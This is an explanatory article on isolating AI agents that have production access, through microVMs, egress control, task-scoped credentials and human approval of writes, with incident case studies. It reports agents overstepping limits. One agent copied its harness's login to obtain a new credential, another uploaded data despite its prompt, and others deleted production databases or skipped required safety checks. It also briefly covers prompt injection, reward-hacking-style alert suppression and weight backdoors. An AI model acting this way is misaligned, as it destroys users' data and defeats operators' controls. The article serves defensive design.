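# MicroVM isolation, task-scoped credentials and human approval of writes for AI agents with production access

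## What are the three controls, and what are they meant to prevent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. Companies now give agents tools that restart services, change databases and deploy code in production systems, the live systems that users or a business depend on. *Production (PROD)*, IF4IT's guide for IT departments, describes production as the environment where real users do real work with real data and feel failures directly. A command that causes an afternoon of repair work on a test copy can stop a shop from selling, or destroy records that have no backup, when an agent runs it in production.

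One design for limiting that damage combines three controls. The agent's code runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts fast and has its own kernel (the core of an operating system) and very few virtual devices. The agent works with task-scoped credentials, keys that cover only what the current task needs and expire with it. A person has to approve every write before it runs. A write is any operation that changes state outside the agent's restricted environment, including deletion, deployment and sending. Microsoft built Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, along these lines, and has published an account of what its engineers learned from a year in production.

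Suppose a shop's checkout service is failing, and an engineer asks an agent to repair it. The agent reads the service's logs and finds that it hangs whenever it loads one particular order, because that order has no currency. To fix this, the agent only needs to add the currency to that database record and restart the checkout service. But with an ordinary administrator's key, it could also reach the shop's payments service, customer table and several years of other orders, none of which the task requires.

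### From text to action

A language model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which a developer lists the available operations and their inputs, and the model chooses when to call them but "never runs anything on its own". To restart the checkout service, for example, the model outputs a structured block containing a tool name, such as `restart_service`, and the argument `checkout`. An ordinary program reads the block, carries out the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

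That program is the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the harness, which runs the loop and routes the calls, from the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent's code and tools run. In the three-control design, the harness also applies policy, so its operators have to trust it, but they don't have to trust the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) classes the model as an untrusted planner working over text that an attacker may have written. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that a modest model can be more dependable than a strong one if its harness restrains destructive actions and keeps a record, so an institution should evaluate the model and the harness together.

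The harness has limited information about what the agent is doing, however. Many agents have a shell, which lets the model issue almost any command. The agent could restart the checkout service with a dedicated tool, a shell command, or a script it had just written. With the script, the harness may receive only a request to run a file. Microsoft's engineers found that an action they had blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel. This is a good reason to place controls at the network and the receiving service too. Agents also have a growing number of ways to act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and a rising share of them take actions.

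Searching the logs is a read because it returns information and leaves the shop's systems unchanged. Correcting the record and restarting the service are writes. Somebody has to label each tool as one or the other. Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, provides hints that indicate whether a tool modifies anything, whether the change is destructive or only adds something, and whether repeating the same call is safe. The program that runs the agent can use these hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation. They are only hints, so a gate that relied on them alone would let mislabeled writes through.

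Reads and writes can also be hard to tell apart in practice. Microsoft's agent once uploaded a test screenshot to a public text-recognition site because it had no tool of its own for reading images. The purpose was to read the image, but the upload was also a write because it sent data to a third party. Surapani and colleagues want a permission check on both reads and writes, though they grant that the consequences differ.

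### Three sources of harm

The checkout repair could go wrong through an honest mistake. The agent might misread a log line and restart the payments service, or mistake the live database for a test copy and try out corrections on it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's incident log. In one, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic separates such misjudgements from overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than its user would approve. In one such case, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Both count as honest mistakes here, because the agent is trying to do its user's task and nobody means any harm.

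Prompt injection does involve an adversary, who puts text in material the agent reads to steer it away from its user's task. Logs are an obvious place for it because they often contain text from outsiders. For example, a customer's delivery note can end up in the checkout log, which the agent reads as text through the same channel as the engineer's request.

The agent may also pursue an aim that its user did not give it. For example, if training has left it with a tendency to get tasks marked as finished, whether or not the fault is gone, it might switch off the alert that reports the failing checkout. Mellafe Zuvic raises the related possibility that someone tampers with a model's weights so that a trigger phrase makes the model take an action the attacker chose. Finding such a backdoor by inspecting the weights is still an open research problem.

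The request an agent sends to a service does not include the reason for it. A request to restart the payments service, for example, carries an operation, a target, some arguments and a credential. The service authenticates the caller by establishing whose credential this is, then checks authorisation, meaning whether that identity may perform this operation on this target. A misread log line, a planted instruction and an aim of the model's own can each produce the same request. Microsoft's engineers write that, at the point of execution, "a hallucinated command and an injected one are the same command".

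A control that acts on the call works against all three causes, even when nobody has detected the cause. Anthropic tuned its automated reviewer (a model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person) mainly on mistakes and overeager behaviour, and argues that a block is the right defence whatever produced the action. Detecting the cause earlier still helps, and Anthropic also scans what the agent reads for signs of injection. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but as Microsoft's engineers point out, they do not reduce the damage from a mistake that gets through.

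Because a restart request looks the same whatever caused it, and the credential is equally valid each time, a service also cannot distinguish a restart that fixes the checkout from one that makes things worse. That takes evidence from outside the request, such as what was in the log and whether someone has already corrected the record. Investigators also need outside evidence to work out which of the three causes led to a bad call. They need an audit log, which is a record of requests, decisions and effects stored where the agent cannot alter it.

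### Where the ideas come from

Operators of shared computers faced most of these problems decades ago. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. The principle was meant to limit damage from accidents as much as from attacks. A program that cannot access the customer table cannot corrupt it by mistake, and when someone misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine.

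Organisations have usually applied the principle to roles. An operator gets every permission that an operator might need, because working out a new set for each job would take too long. Noyan (2026) writes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that many enterprises provision their agents the same way, which leaves every credential exposed whether or not the current task uses it. Noyan thinks granting permissions by role is no longer necessary, because an agent's task arrives as text that a machine can read and match to permissions. In the shop, a role-based credential would let the agent restart every service, while a task-scoped one would cover only the checkout service.

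A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term to describe an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system gave a compiler there a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the billing information was lost. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

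An agent is in much the same position, and the confusion can arise in two ways. First, a user may get the agent to do something the user isn't permitted to do, as happened at Tymshare. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent with access for everyone's salary. Second, injected text may cause the agent to misuse its permissions, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use.

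Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies one object and grants access to it. With one capability for the statistics file and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, the compiler could not have confused the two. A credential for a single service or record applies the same idea, but it probably helps an agent less than capabilities would help a compiler. The compiler's code would determine which capability went with which output, whereas a model chooses among its credentials after reading text from many sources. A narrow credential limits the damage a confused agent can do, but it doesn't prevent the confusion.

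The precedent for the approval gate is change control, in which an engineer proposes a change to a live system and someone else reviews it before it goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the general device a "prescript", a rule to follow before access that creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Microsoft's engineers compare agents with human operators, noting that nobody gives an operator unlimited rights on a promise to be careful. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls during one incident and change its plan between any two of them, so a review process that suits a handful of changes a week will need to change.

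### What each control decides

The microVM limits where the agent's code runs and what it can reach. Inside it, the agent may write scripts, install packages and break things. An egress control, enforced outside the microVM, restricts which outside addresses the agent may connect to. For the checkout repair, it allows connections only to the log store, the orders database and the system that manages the shop's services.

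The credential limits which operations those systems will accept. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, which in this example would be reading the checkout logs, updating one order and restarting one service. The agent doesn't need to hold the credential, because a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox, can add it to each permitted request. Anthropic adopted this kind of arrangement because, when credentials and generated code share an environment, an injected instruction can expose the credentials just by getting the model to read that environment.

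The approval gate settles whether a change should happen now by holding each write until an authorised approver accepts or refuses it. The approval should be a bound approval, valid only for one exact operation, target and set of arguments, so that permission to set the currency on one order does not extend to the next. In production, Microsoft currently lets reads run unattended, makes writes wait for a person and blocks deletions. Its engineers consider this safe but crude, because it treats every change alike. They write that if each meaningful action needs a confirmation, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time".

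The controls overlap only partly, as a few wrong calls in the checkout repair show. The table assumes that each control works as intended and that the proposed writes reach the gate.

| Wrong call | MicroVM and egress control | Task-scoped credential | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send order data to an unknown website | Stops it | No effect: the website asks for no credential | Stops it if the approver objects |
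| Restart the payments service | No effect: the address is one the task needs | Stops it | Stops it if the approver notices the name |
| Restart checkout before correcting the record | No effect | No effect: the restart is within scope | Stops it if the approver checks the record first |
| Enter the wrong currency in the right record | No effect | No effect: the update is within scope | Stops it if the approver compares it with the order |
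| Read more of the checkout logs than the repair needs | No effect | No effect: the logs are within scope | No effect: reads do not wait |

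## What does a microVM stop?

To repair the checkout service, the agent might write a script to search the logs, download a package the script needs, and run them together without anyone having reviewed either. A microVM lets this code do anything to the virtual machine it runs in, but keeps it away from the physical computer underneath, other agents on that computer, and the harness.

### How the confinement works

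A program has to ask the kernel, through a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel controls the hardware, so an attacker who exploits a bug in it can take over the whole computer. Attackers often don't need such a bug, because many coding agents run as ordinary processes on a developer's laptop, with all the developer's permissions. In *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), published by Docker, which makes container software, a developer describes letting an agent rebuild a 146-post blog this way. Every package the agent installed ran with the developer's permissions.

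Code in a microVM makes its system calls to a guest kernel, which serves only that virtual machine. The guest kernel runs directly on the processor, but in a restricted mode. The processor limits which memory the guest can use, and returns control to the host (the physical computer and its own kernel) when the guest attempts something outside those limits. This processor feature is called hardware virtualisation. On Linux, a part of the host kernel called KVM manages it.

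The guest also needs a disk and a network card, which a host program called the virtual machine monitor imitates. When the agent's script saves a file, the guest kernel sends the data to a virtual disk, the monitor receives it, and the host kernel stores it in that microVM's own disk image. So an attacker inside the guest can attack the host mainly through KVM and the processor, or through the monitor's virtual devices.

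The monitor has usually been the larger target. QEMU, a widely used monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and can imitate over 40 devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a much smaller monitor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run code from many customers on the same computers. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It offers a guest a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller, but no USB, sound or video. The guest gets a raw disk instead of a shared folder because file systems are large and complex programs, and sharing a folder would expose the host's file system to attack.

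Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as untrusted. An attacker who takes it over gains the microVM and whatever is in it, but still has to get through KVM or the monitor. In case the monitor has a bug, a wrapper called the jailer restricts the monitor's process before the guest starts. The jailer removes the process's privileges, hides other processes and networks from it, and leaves it only the files that this microVM needs. It also limits the process to 24 system calls, with further checks on their arguments, whereas QEMU can need up to 270. Code that broke out of the guest through the monitor would still be confined by these restrictions and would need another bug to get further.

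MicroVM isolation adds little startup time or memory overhead. In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker started a microVM in under 125 milliseconds, with a memory overhead of less than 5 MB. They measured about 3 MB, against 131 MB for QEMU. Firecracker's specification still sets the limits at 125 milliseconds and 5 MiB, and its developers enforce them with continuous tests, according to an April 2026 copy of the project's README. The startup time is measured from the start command to the guest's first program, so it excludes loading the agent's tools. It also assumes a stripped-down kernel. The standard Ubuntu kernel took another 900 milliseconds in the 2020 tests.

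Disk access was slower in a Firecracker guest, which managed about 13,000 small reads a second in 2020 on hardware capable of more than 340,000, though the team expected to fix this. I/O speed probably matters less for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model than for a database. The developer in Docker's post timed the same software build at 105 seconds on the laptop and 89 in a microVM, a difference the post attributes to noise. That microVM ran on Docker's own monitor, so its start-up overhead is not a measure of Firecracker's.

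The "micro" in microVM refers to the monitor, not the size of the guest. Huici points out in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* that a 10 GB Ubuntu system running under Firecracker is still a microVM.

### Processes, containers, interceptors and microVMs

A container is a group of processes whose access the host kernel restricts. The kernel shows them their own files, process list and network, limits how much memory and processor time they use, and filters their system calls. A container has no guest kernel. gVisor, made by Google, is a middle ground between a container and a virtual machine. It is an ordinary program that intercepts the code's system calls and handles most of them itself, so it needs far fewer of the host kernel's functions.

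| Method | What handles the code's system calls | What an attacker has to break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The host kernel | Nothing, for whatever the user's account can reach; a bug in the kernel or a privileged program for the rest |
| Container | The host kernel, behind a filter | The host kernel, through a call that the filter allows, or the software that sets up the container |
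| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program | The substitute kernel, then the host kernel through the few calls that remain |
| MicroVM | Its own guest kernel | KVM or the processor; or the monitor, then the jailer's restrictions |

A container's system call filter has to allow every call that the program inside needs. According to Agache and colleagues, a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. An agent that installs packages as it goes is closer to the Ubuntu case, so its operator can't tighten the filter much without breaking things. In a microVM, the guest kernel can offer all the system calls, because they don't go to the host.

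Huici, whose company Unikraft sells microVM infrastructure, says an operator has to trust roughly 40 million lines of code for a container and 250,000 for a virtual machine. This comparison exaggerates the gap. The container figure includes the entire Linux source tree, much of which any one computer never runs. The virtual machine figure covers only the hypervisor, KVM, although Firecracker also relies on the host kernel for scheduling, memory and disk access.

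Huici's list of container escapes is better evidence. It gives nine notable flaws from 2024 and 2025, and attackers were exploiting at least one of them by mid-2026. Only one was in the Linux kernel itself, and the other eight were in software around it, such as the tools that set up containers or give them access to graphics chips. Containers therefore look like a weak boundary for hostile code, but the size of the shared kernel doesn't explain most of these failures. An operator who moves to microVMs should be just as careful with the software that sets them up.

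Cloud providers use different methods to isolate code that agents generate. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, lists microVMs at AWS and Microsoft's Azure, gVisor at Google, and containers at Cloudflare. In its post, Docker recommends choosing a method according to how far the operator trusts the code. Docker considers a hardened container good enough when a developer reviews each of the agent's steps, and a microVM necessary when nobody does. By Docker's standard, an agent that investigates production faults by itself needs a microVM. Microsoft's engineers chose microVMs for theirs because containers share the host kernel.

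Separate virtual machines on the same computer share a processor and memory chips, and code can sometimes infer a neighbour's data from small differences in timing. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop every attack of this kind. They advise operators to turn off several features that make sharing more efficient, including one that runs two threads on the same processor core, and AWS does so on its own Firecracker computers. A microVM's strength therefore depends partly on how carefully the operator configures the host computer. Isolation boundaries have also failed in practice. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that got past theirs, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) adds cases at Anthropic and Google in which test environments mistakenly left real systems within reach.

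### One machine per task

Because microVMs start quickly, an operator can give each task a new one and destroy it afterwards. In the checkout example, this would remove the agent's scripts, the packages it installed, its copies of the logs, and any instructions an attacker had saved on the microVM's disk.

Reusing machines is cheaper, and AWS does it for ordinary Lambda functions, which are short programs that customers run on its servers. Each microVM serves one function at a time but handles many calls to it in a row, for up to 12 hours. Agache and colleagues show this with a function that adds one to a counter on each call. The count keeps rising because memory survives between calls. This is harmless when the same code runs each time, but with an agent, a file left over from one user's task could influence what the agent does for another user.

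AWS announced a separate product, Lambda MicroVMs, in *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* in June 2026. It runs code from users or AI in Firecracker microVMs with up to 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, for at most eight hours. The AWS documentation describes each microVM as an environment for one tenant, user session or job. The operator builds an image with the necessary software and starts a microVM from it for each task. The service can suspend the microVM when idle and resume it when traffic returns. The operator terminates the microVM when the job ends, after which it cannot restart.

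These machines start quickly because they resume from a snapshot instead of booting. When the operator builds the image, Lambda starts the software once and takes the snapshot, and each new microVM continues from that point. AWS's *Working with snapshots* says a snapshot contains the memory of every running process, all the files on the disk, and any open network connections. If a password was in memory when Lambda took the snapshot, every microVM from that image has the password.

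Two microVMs with the same memory can also produce the same sequence of "random" numbers, because programs often generate them from a starting value in memory. Brooker (2022), one of Firecracker's designers, notes that many systems use random identifiers as database keys and to label requests in logs. If two agents produced the same request identifier, an investigator could attribute one agent's action to the other. AWS advises developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM has started, and to use random-number libraries that draw on the operating system's source of randomness. For an agent with production access, the operator should also take the snapshot before any task begins and keep credentials out of it.

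Suspending a microVM saves its memory and disk, but only so that the same microVM can resume later. This could be useful while an agent waits for a person to approve a write. But the resumed microVM still contains everything it did before, including any harmful files or planted instructions. Operators who want a clean start have to launch a new one.

Destroying the sandbox also does not erase information that has already left it. Microsoft's agent once found a password in a customer's code repository, quoted it in its findings, and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. That memory is meant to last from one task to the next, so deleting the machine where the agent found the password would not have erased the saved copy.

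### Egress control

A microVM with an open internet connection can still send the shop's customer records to any website. The hardware boundary prevents code from reaching the host's memory and files, but the network connection is a permitted way out. Egress control closes most of that route with a default-deny rule, which blocks every outside address except those on a list, such as the three systems the checkout repair needs.

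The rule has to operate outside the guest. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent has full administrator rights inside its microVM so that it can install packages and build software. It could also use those rights to switch off a firewall inside the guest, but it has no such rights on the host, where Docker places its network controls. Microsoft also enforces default-deny at a boundary that the model can't change. Its agent could still try to upload a screenshot to a public text-recognition site, as it once did, but the request would now fail.

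Docker's sandboxes show what such a control has to cover. Web requests go to a proxy on the host, which decrypts them, checks the destination against the operator's policy, and encrypts them again. The proxy can also serve as the credential proxy. According to Docker's documentation, the sandbox allows other TCP connections only if a rule matches the destination. It blocks ICMP (the protocol behind "ping") and, by default, outgoing UDP. Address lookups go through a resolver that applies the same policy. If the policy covered only web traffic, a program could use one of these other protocols to get data out.

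A microVM doesn't necessarily come with any of this. According to AWS's *Networking*, Lambda MicroVMs have public internet access by default. To restrict it, the operator has to route outgoing traffic through a private network and write rules there. The operator chooses this route when starting the microVM and can't change it while the microVM is running. Docker offers three policies: one allows nearly everything, one blocks by default but permits common development sites, and one blocks everything the operator hasn't listed. Raftari recommends checking the boundary while the agent is operating, since what the network allows may not match the written rules. A simple way is to attempt a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox and confirm that it fails.

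Even a strict list has a weakness, which Docker acknowledges, because its proxy filters by domain and not by content. If the list includes github.com, an agent can read documentation there, copy a repository, or publish a file full of secrets. The list works better the fewer such general-purpose sites it includes. A production agent may therefore be easier to restrict than a coding agent, since it mainly needs a few internal systems, while a coding agent may need packages from all over the internet.

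Some openings in the isolation are deliberate. Docker's coding sandboxes share the project folder with the developer's laptop, because changing those files is the agent's job. Some of the files run automatically on the laptop, outside the microVM, when the developer uses ordinary tools. Docker's security documentation also lists an optional shared folder for the agent's skills, and a connection that lets programs in the sandbox sign things with the developer's keys without getting access to the keys themselves. Docker's post suggests treating the agent's files like a contribution from a stranger and reading them before running anything. The same goes for a script that a production agent writes in its sandbox and an engineer later runs on a live server.

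Egress control can also keep an agent from bypassing other controls. In a design that AWS published in 2026, a gateway checks each of the agent's tool calls against written rules, which might allow a deployment to a test system but refuse one to production. Because the gateway can only check calls that pass through it, AWS advises operators to restrict the microVM's network so that the agent can't call the deployment service directly. The shop could do the same for its approval gate, so that a script in the microVM could reach the system that restarts services only through the gate.

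### Why the harness moved outside

Many agents began with the harness, the tools and the model's code on one machine. Microsoft's engineers inherited this layout from coding assistants, where a developer is usually watching. The layout lets the model's code reach the harness that is supposed to govern it. In an early test, Microsoft's agent used the harness's source code to get a new credential after its original one expired. Adding more checks to the harness would not have solved this, because code on the same machine can read, change or stop them.

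Microsoft split the system in two. The model's reasoning and the harness now run in a trusted environment, and each agent's code and tools run in a separate microVM. A narrow interface connects the two environments. The code that sets policy and fetches credentials is no longer on a file system that the agent can read.

In April 2026, Anthropic described a similar change to Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. Much of the motivation was practical. Anthropic had kept everything in one container, so a crash lost the whole session. Faults were also hard to diagnose, because the container often held user data and engineers couldn't simply open it to inspect it. Security was another reason, since the credentials were in the same container as the generated code.

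In the new design, the harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and some input and receiving text. If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can ask for another sandbox. A session log, stored outside the harness and the sandbox, records each event. If the harness crashes, a new one can continue from the last recorded event. The approval gate therefore doesn't lose the task's history when a sandbox breaks or is compromised.

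The change also made the service faster. The harness now creates a sandbox only when the model needs one, so a session can begin before one exists. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%. Anthropic describes its sandboxes as containers, but its harness doesn't depend on the kind of sandbox it calls, so an operator could separate the harness first and move to microVMs later.

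AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes an existing way to combine its services with Anthropic's. Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, while the customer runs the tools in its own AWS account. When a session starts, Anthropic sends a signed message to that account, where a small launcher program checks the signature and starts a microVM for the session. A worker program inside the microVM carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. The microVM can shut down when the session ends.

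This setup separates the harness from the sandbox but doesn't by itself provide the other protections. The microVM has open internet access unless the customer restricts it. The sandbox also contains credentials, because the worker reads a key for Anthropic's service while it runs and the microVM has its own AWS permissions. A customer who wants the three-control design still has to restrict network access and decide what the AWS permissions allow.

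## Why is isolation not enough for an agent with production access?

An agent can't repair the checkout service from a fully isolated machine. It has to read the production logs, update the production database and restart the service, so the operator has to allow connections to those systems and supply valid credentials for them. If the database credential also permits deletion, the agent could delete the orders table by mistake. Neither the microVM nor the egress control would stop it, because the request would use an allowed connection and a valid credential.

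In *Why your microVM sandbox solves a particular problem very well*, decodebytes argues that a microVM only keeps code from breaking out and affecting the host. It doesn't control how the agent uses the files, keys and connections that its operator had to give it. decodebytes is promoting a different kind of sandbox tool in the post, but recommends using it with a microVM, and the argument holds without that tool.

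An operator could keep the agent out of production and have it write recommendations instead. That may suit some tasks, but an engineer then has to carry out every repair.

### Four incidents at Microsoft

Microsoft's engineers rebuilt Azure SRE Agent after four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

One incident happened during a test in which the agent proposed code changes on GitHub. Its short-lived access token expired, and the harness should have fetched a new one. Instead, the agent read the harness's source code, worked out how it logged in to GitHub, and started the same login procedure itself. The procedure needs a person to confirm the login, so the agent asked a researcher, who did. The agent then saved the new access token to its disk, along with a refresh token for getting more. Microsoft blames the lack of isolation between the agent and the harness. The original token's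 expiry gave little protection because the agent could get a replacement. The incident also suggests that requiring a person's confirmation adds little protection if that person doesn't realise what they are authorising.

The agent uploaded a screenshot to a public text-recognition site even though its prompt told it not to send data out. The screenshot was a test image attached to an alert, but the agent could have sent a customer's screenshot to the same company, which Microsoft had never vetted. A default-deny egress rule would have stopped the upload. Microsoft's engineers point out that such a rule helps less against stolen credentials, because a thief can often receive them at an address the agent needs for its work, such as GitHub.

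The password that the agent found in a customer's code repository and saved to its memory is harder to deal with. The password also spread to the investigation notes and to other agents working on the task, and no routine for replacing exposed passwords would have covered those copies. None of the three controls reliably prevents this. The agent had good reason to read the repository, and reads don't require approval. If the approval rule had covered the agent's memory, it could have held the save for approval, but the model would already have read the password. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them.

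The last incident involved a routine maintenance task, deallocating virtual machines, which shuts them down and releases their hardware. The agent was instructed to do this only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent should have stopped and asked for help, but it matched the situation to an earlier one in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Microsoft's engineers call this "Right authority, wrong action". The agent hadn't stolen a credential or evaded the network rules, and a task-scoped credential would have included permission to deallocate. An approver could have stopped it by noticing that two checks were missing. Microsoft did have an approval policy, but the agent's request took a path that the policy didn't cover.

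### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, according to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it found that two credentials didn't match. To fix this, it deleted a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

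The agent found a token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The request deleted the volume that held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups on that same volume. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored its service from a three-month-old backup.

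When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the other facts. Crane also says the agent's written rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: "The request was authenticated, and our API honored it." The API would have honoured an authenticated request from a deployment script too. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the agent used an older interface that deleted the volume at once.

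The two sides disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that it could do anything else. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has full administrator rights, and says customers had wanted narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but PocketOS had one for its whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

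Both could be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited by where they work, and he mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps that log in on a user's behalf. A token for managing the live system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its database, though a token limited to staging could not have. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used an AWS key, but this is probably a mistake, because Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and both published the request.

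Railway recovered the data from separate disaster backups. Crane said this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive heard about the problem (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway now also delays deletions through its API by 48 hours.

A task-scoped credential would have prevented the loss if the agent could not reach a broader token. A microVM might have helped by hiding the file that contained the token, but only if that file was outside the folders the agent needed. An approval gate might not have stopped the request, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, because an approver who shared the agent's assumption about staging might have approved it.

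### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers what they are spending, had an outage in mainland China. Rosner-Uddin reported in the Financial Times (*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026) that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the operators using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, though they normally would.

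In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to user error in the form of a misconfigured role. It said any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had contacted the company about the outage. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

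Rosner-Uddin's sources described a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The dispute over the December outage is mostly about blame. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and by both accounts the permissions were too broad. "User error" is a fair description if an engineer set those permissions wrongly, but the error still gave an agent the power to delete a live system. A credential without that power would have prevented the deletion. A second person might also have rejected the plan, and Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access.

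Docker uses the outage to promote its microVM product. In Docker's reconstruction, however, a proxy outside the microVM prevents the deletion. The proxy either blocks the address or attaches a read-only credential, so that the service would reject the deletion. Docker also assumes, without citing a source, that the engineer asked Kiro only to investigate and propose a fix. Rosner-Uddin's sources say that engineers let Kiro make the changes itself. Making changes requires a write credential and a connection to the system that accepts them, so Docker's read-only setup would have prevented the repair as well as the deletion.

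### A live database mistaken for a test one

On 28 July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 wiped the live database of a developer's personal website, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems unattended. Antipov's (2026) *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") takes its title from the agent's message to the developer.

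The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure. Prisma needed a disposable "shadow" database for this, where it could replay the project's past changes. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, explains that the tool wiped the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. Prisma usually created this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, so the user had to supply an address, and the agent supplied the live database's address.

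Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated list of changes. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the list didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

A microVM would have made no difference here, because the agent needed the live database for its task. A read-only login, or a login to a test copy, would have prevented the wipe, though the developer would then have needed another way to apply the repairs. Approval looks less dependable in this case, because a command called `diff` sounds like a read, and a gate that classified commands by name might have let it through. To catch it, a human reviewer would have had to check which database the address belonged to.

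Madden argues that such incidents are failures of the tools, not the agents. Prisma 8 removes one hazard by no longer using a shadow database, but Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process with the production login from opening its own connection and running arbitrary commands.

### Which control would have stopped each incident

In some incidents, isolation alone would have been enough. Docker mentions an agent that ran `rm -rf ~/` on a developer's Mac, a command that deletes everything in the user's home directory. An agent in a microVM with access to only the project folder could not have reached the other files.

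*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which OpenClaw, an AI agent, deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta who had told it to wait for her approval. She believes it lost this instruction when it summarised its conversation history. An approval gate outside the agent would have been enough to hold the deletions, whether or not the model still had the instruction.

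The table compares these two incidents with the others. "Isolation" includes egress control.

| Incident | Isolation | Task-scoped credential | Approval of writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home directory deleted | Absent; enough by itself | No effect: local files need no credential | Enough if the approver read the command |
| Screenshot uploaded | Egress control absent; enough by itself | No effect: the website asked for no credential | Enough if uploads counted as writes and the approver objected |
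| GitHub login copied | Absent; would have hidden the harness's login code | Token expired, but the agent replaced it | A researcher completed the login when asked |
| Password memorised | No effect | No effect: the task included reading the repository | Could have stopped only the later copies |
| Virtual machine deallocated | No effect | No effect: the task included deallocation | Bypassed; enough if the approver noticed the missing checks |
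| PocketOS database deleted | Enough only if it hid the file with the token | Absent; enough by itself | Absent; enough if the approver identified the volume |
| Cost Explorer environment deleted | No effect | Too broad; enough if it excluded deletion | No second approver; enough if that person rejected the plan |
| Live database used as a test one | No effect: the task needed the live database | Absent; a read-only or test login was enough | Absent; enough if the approver checked the address |
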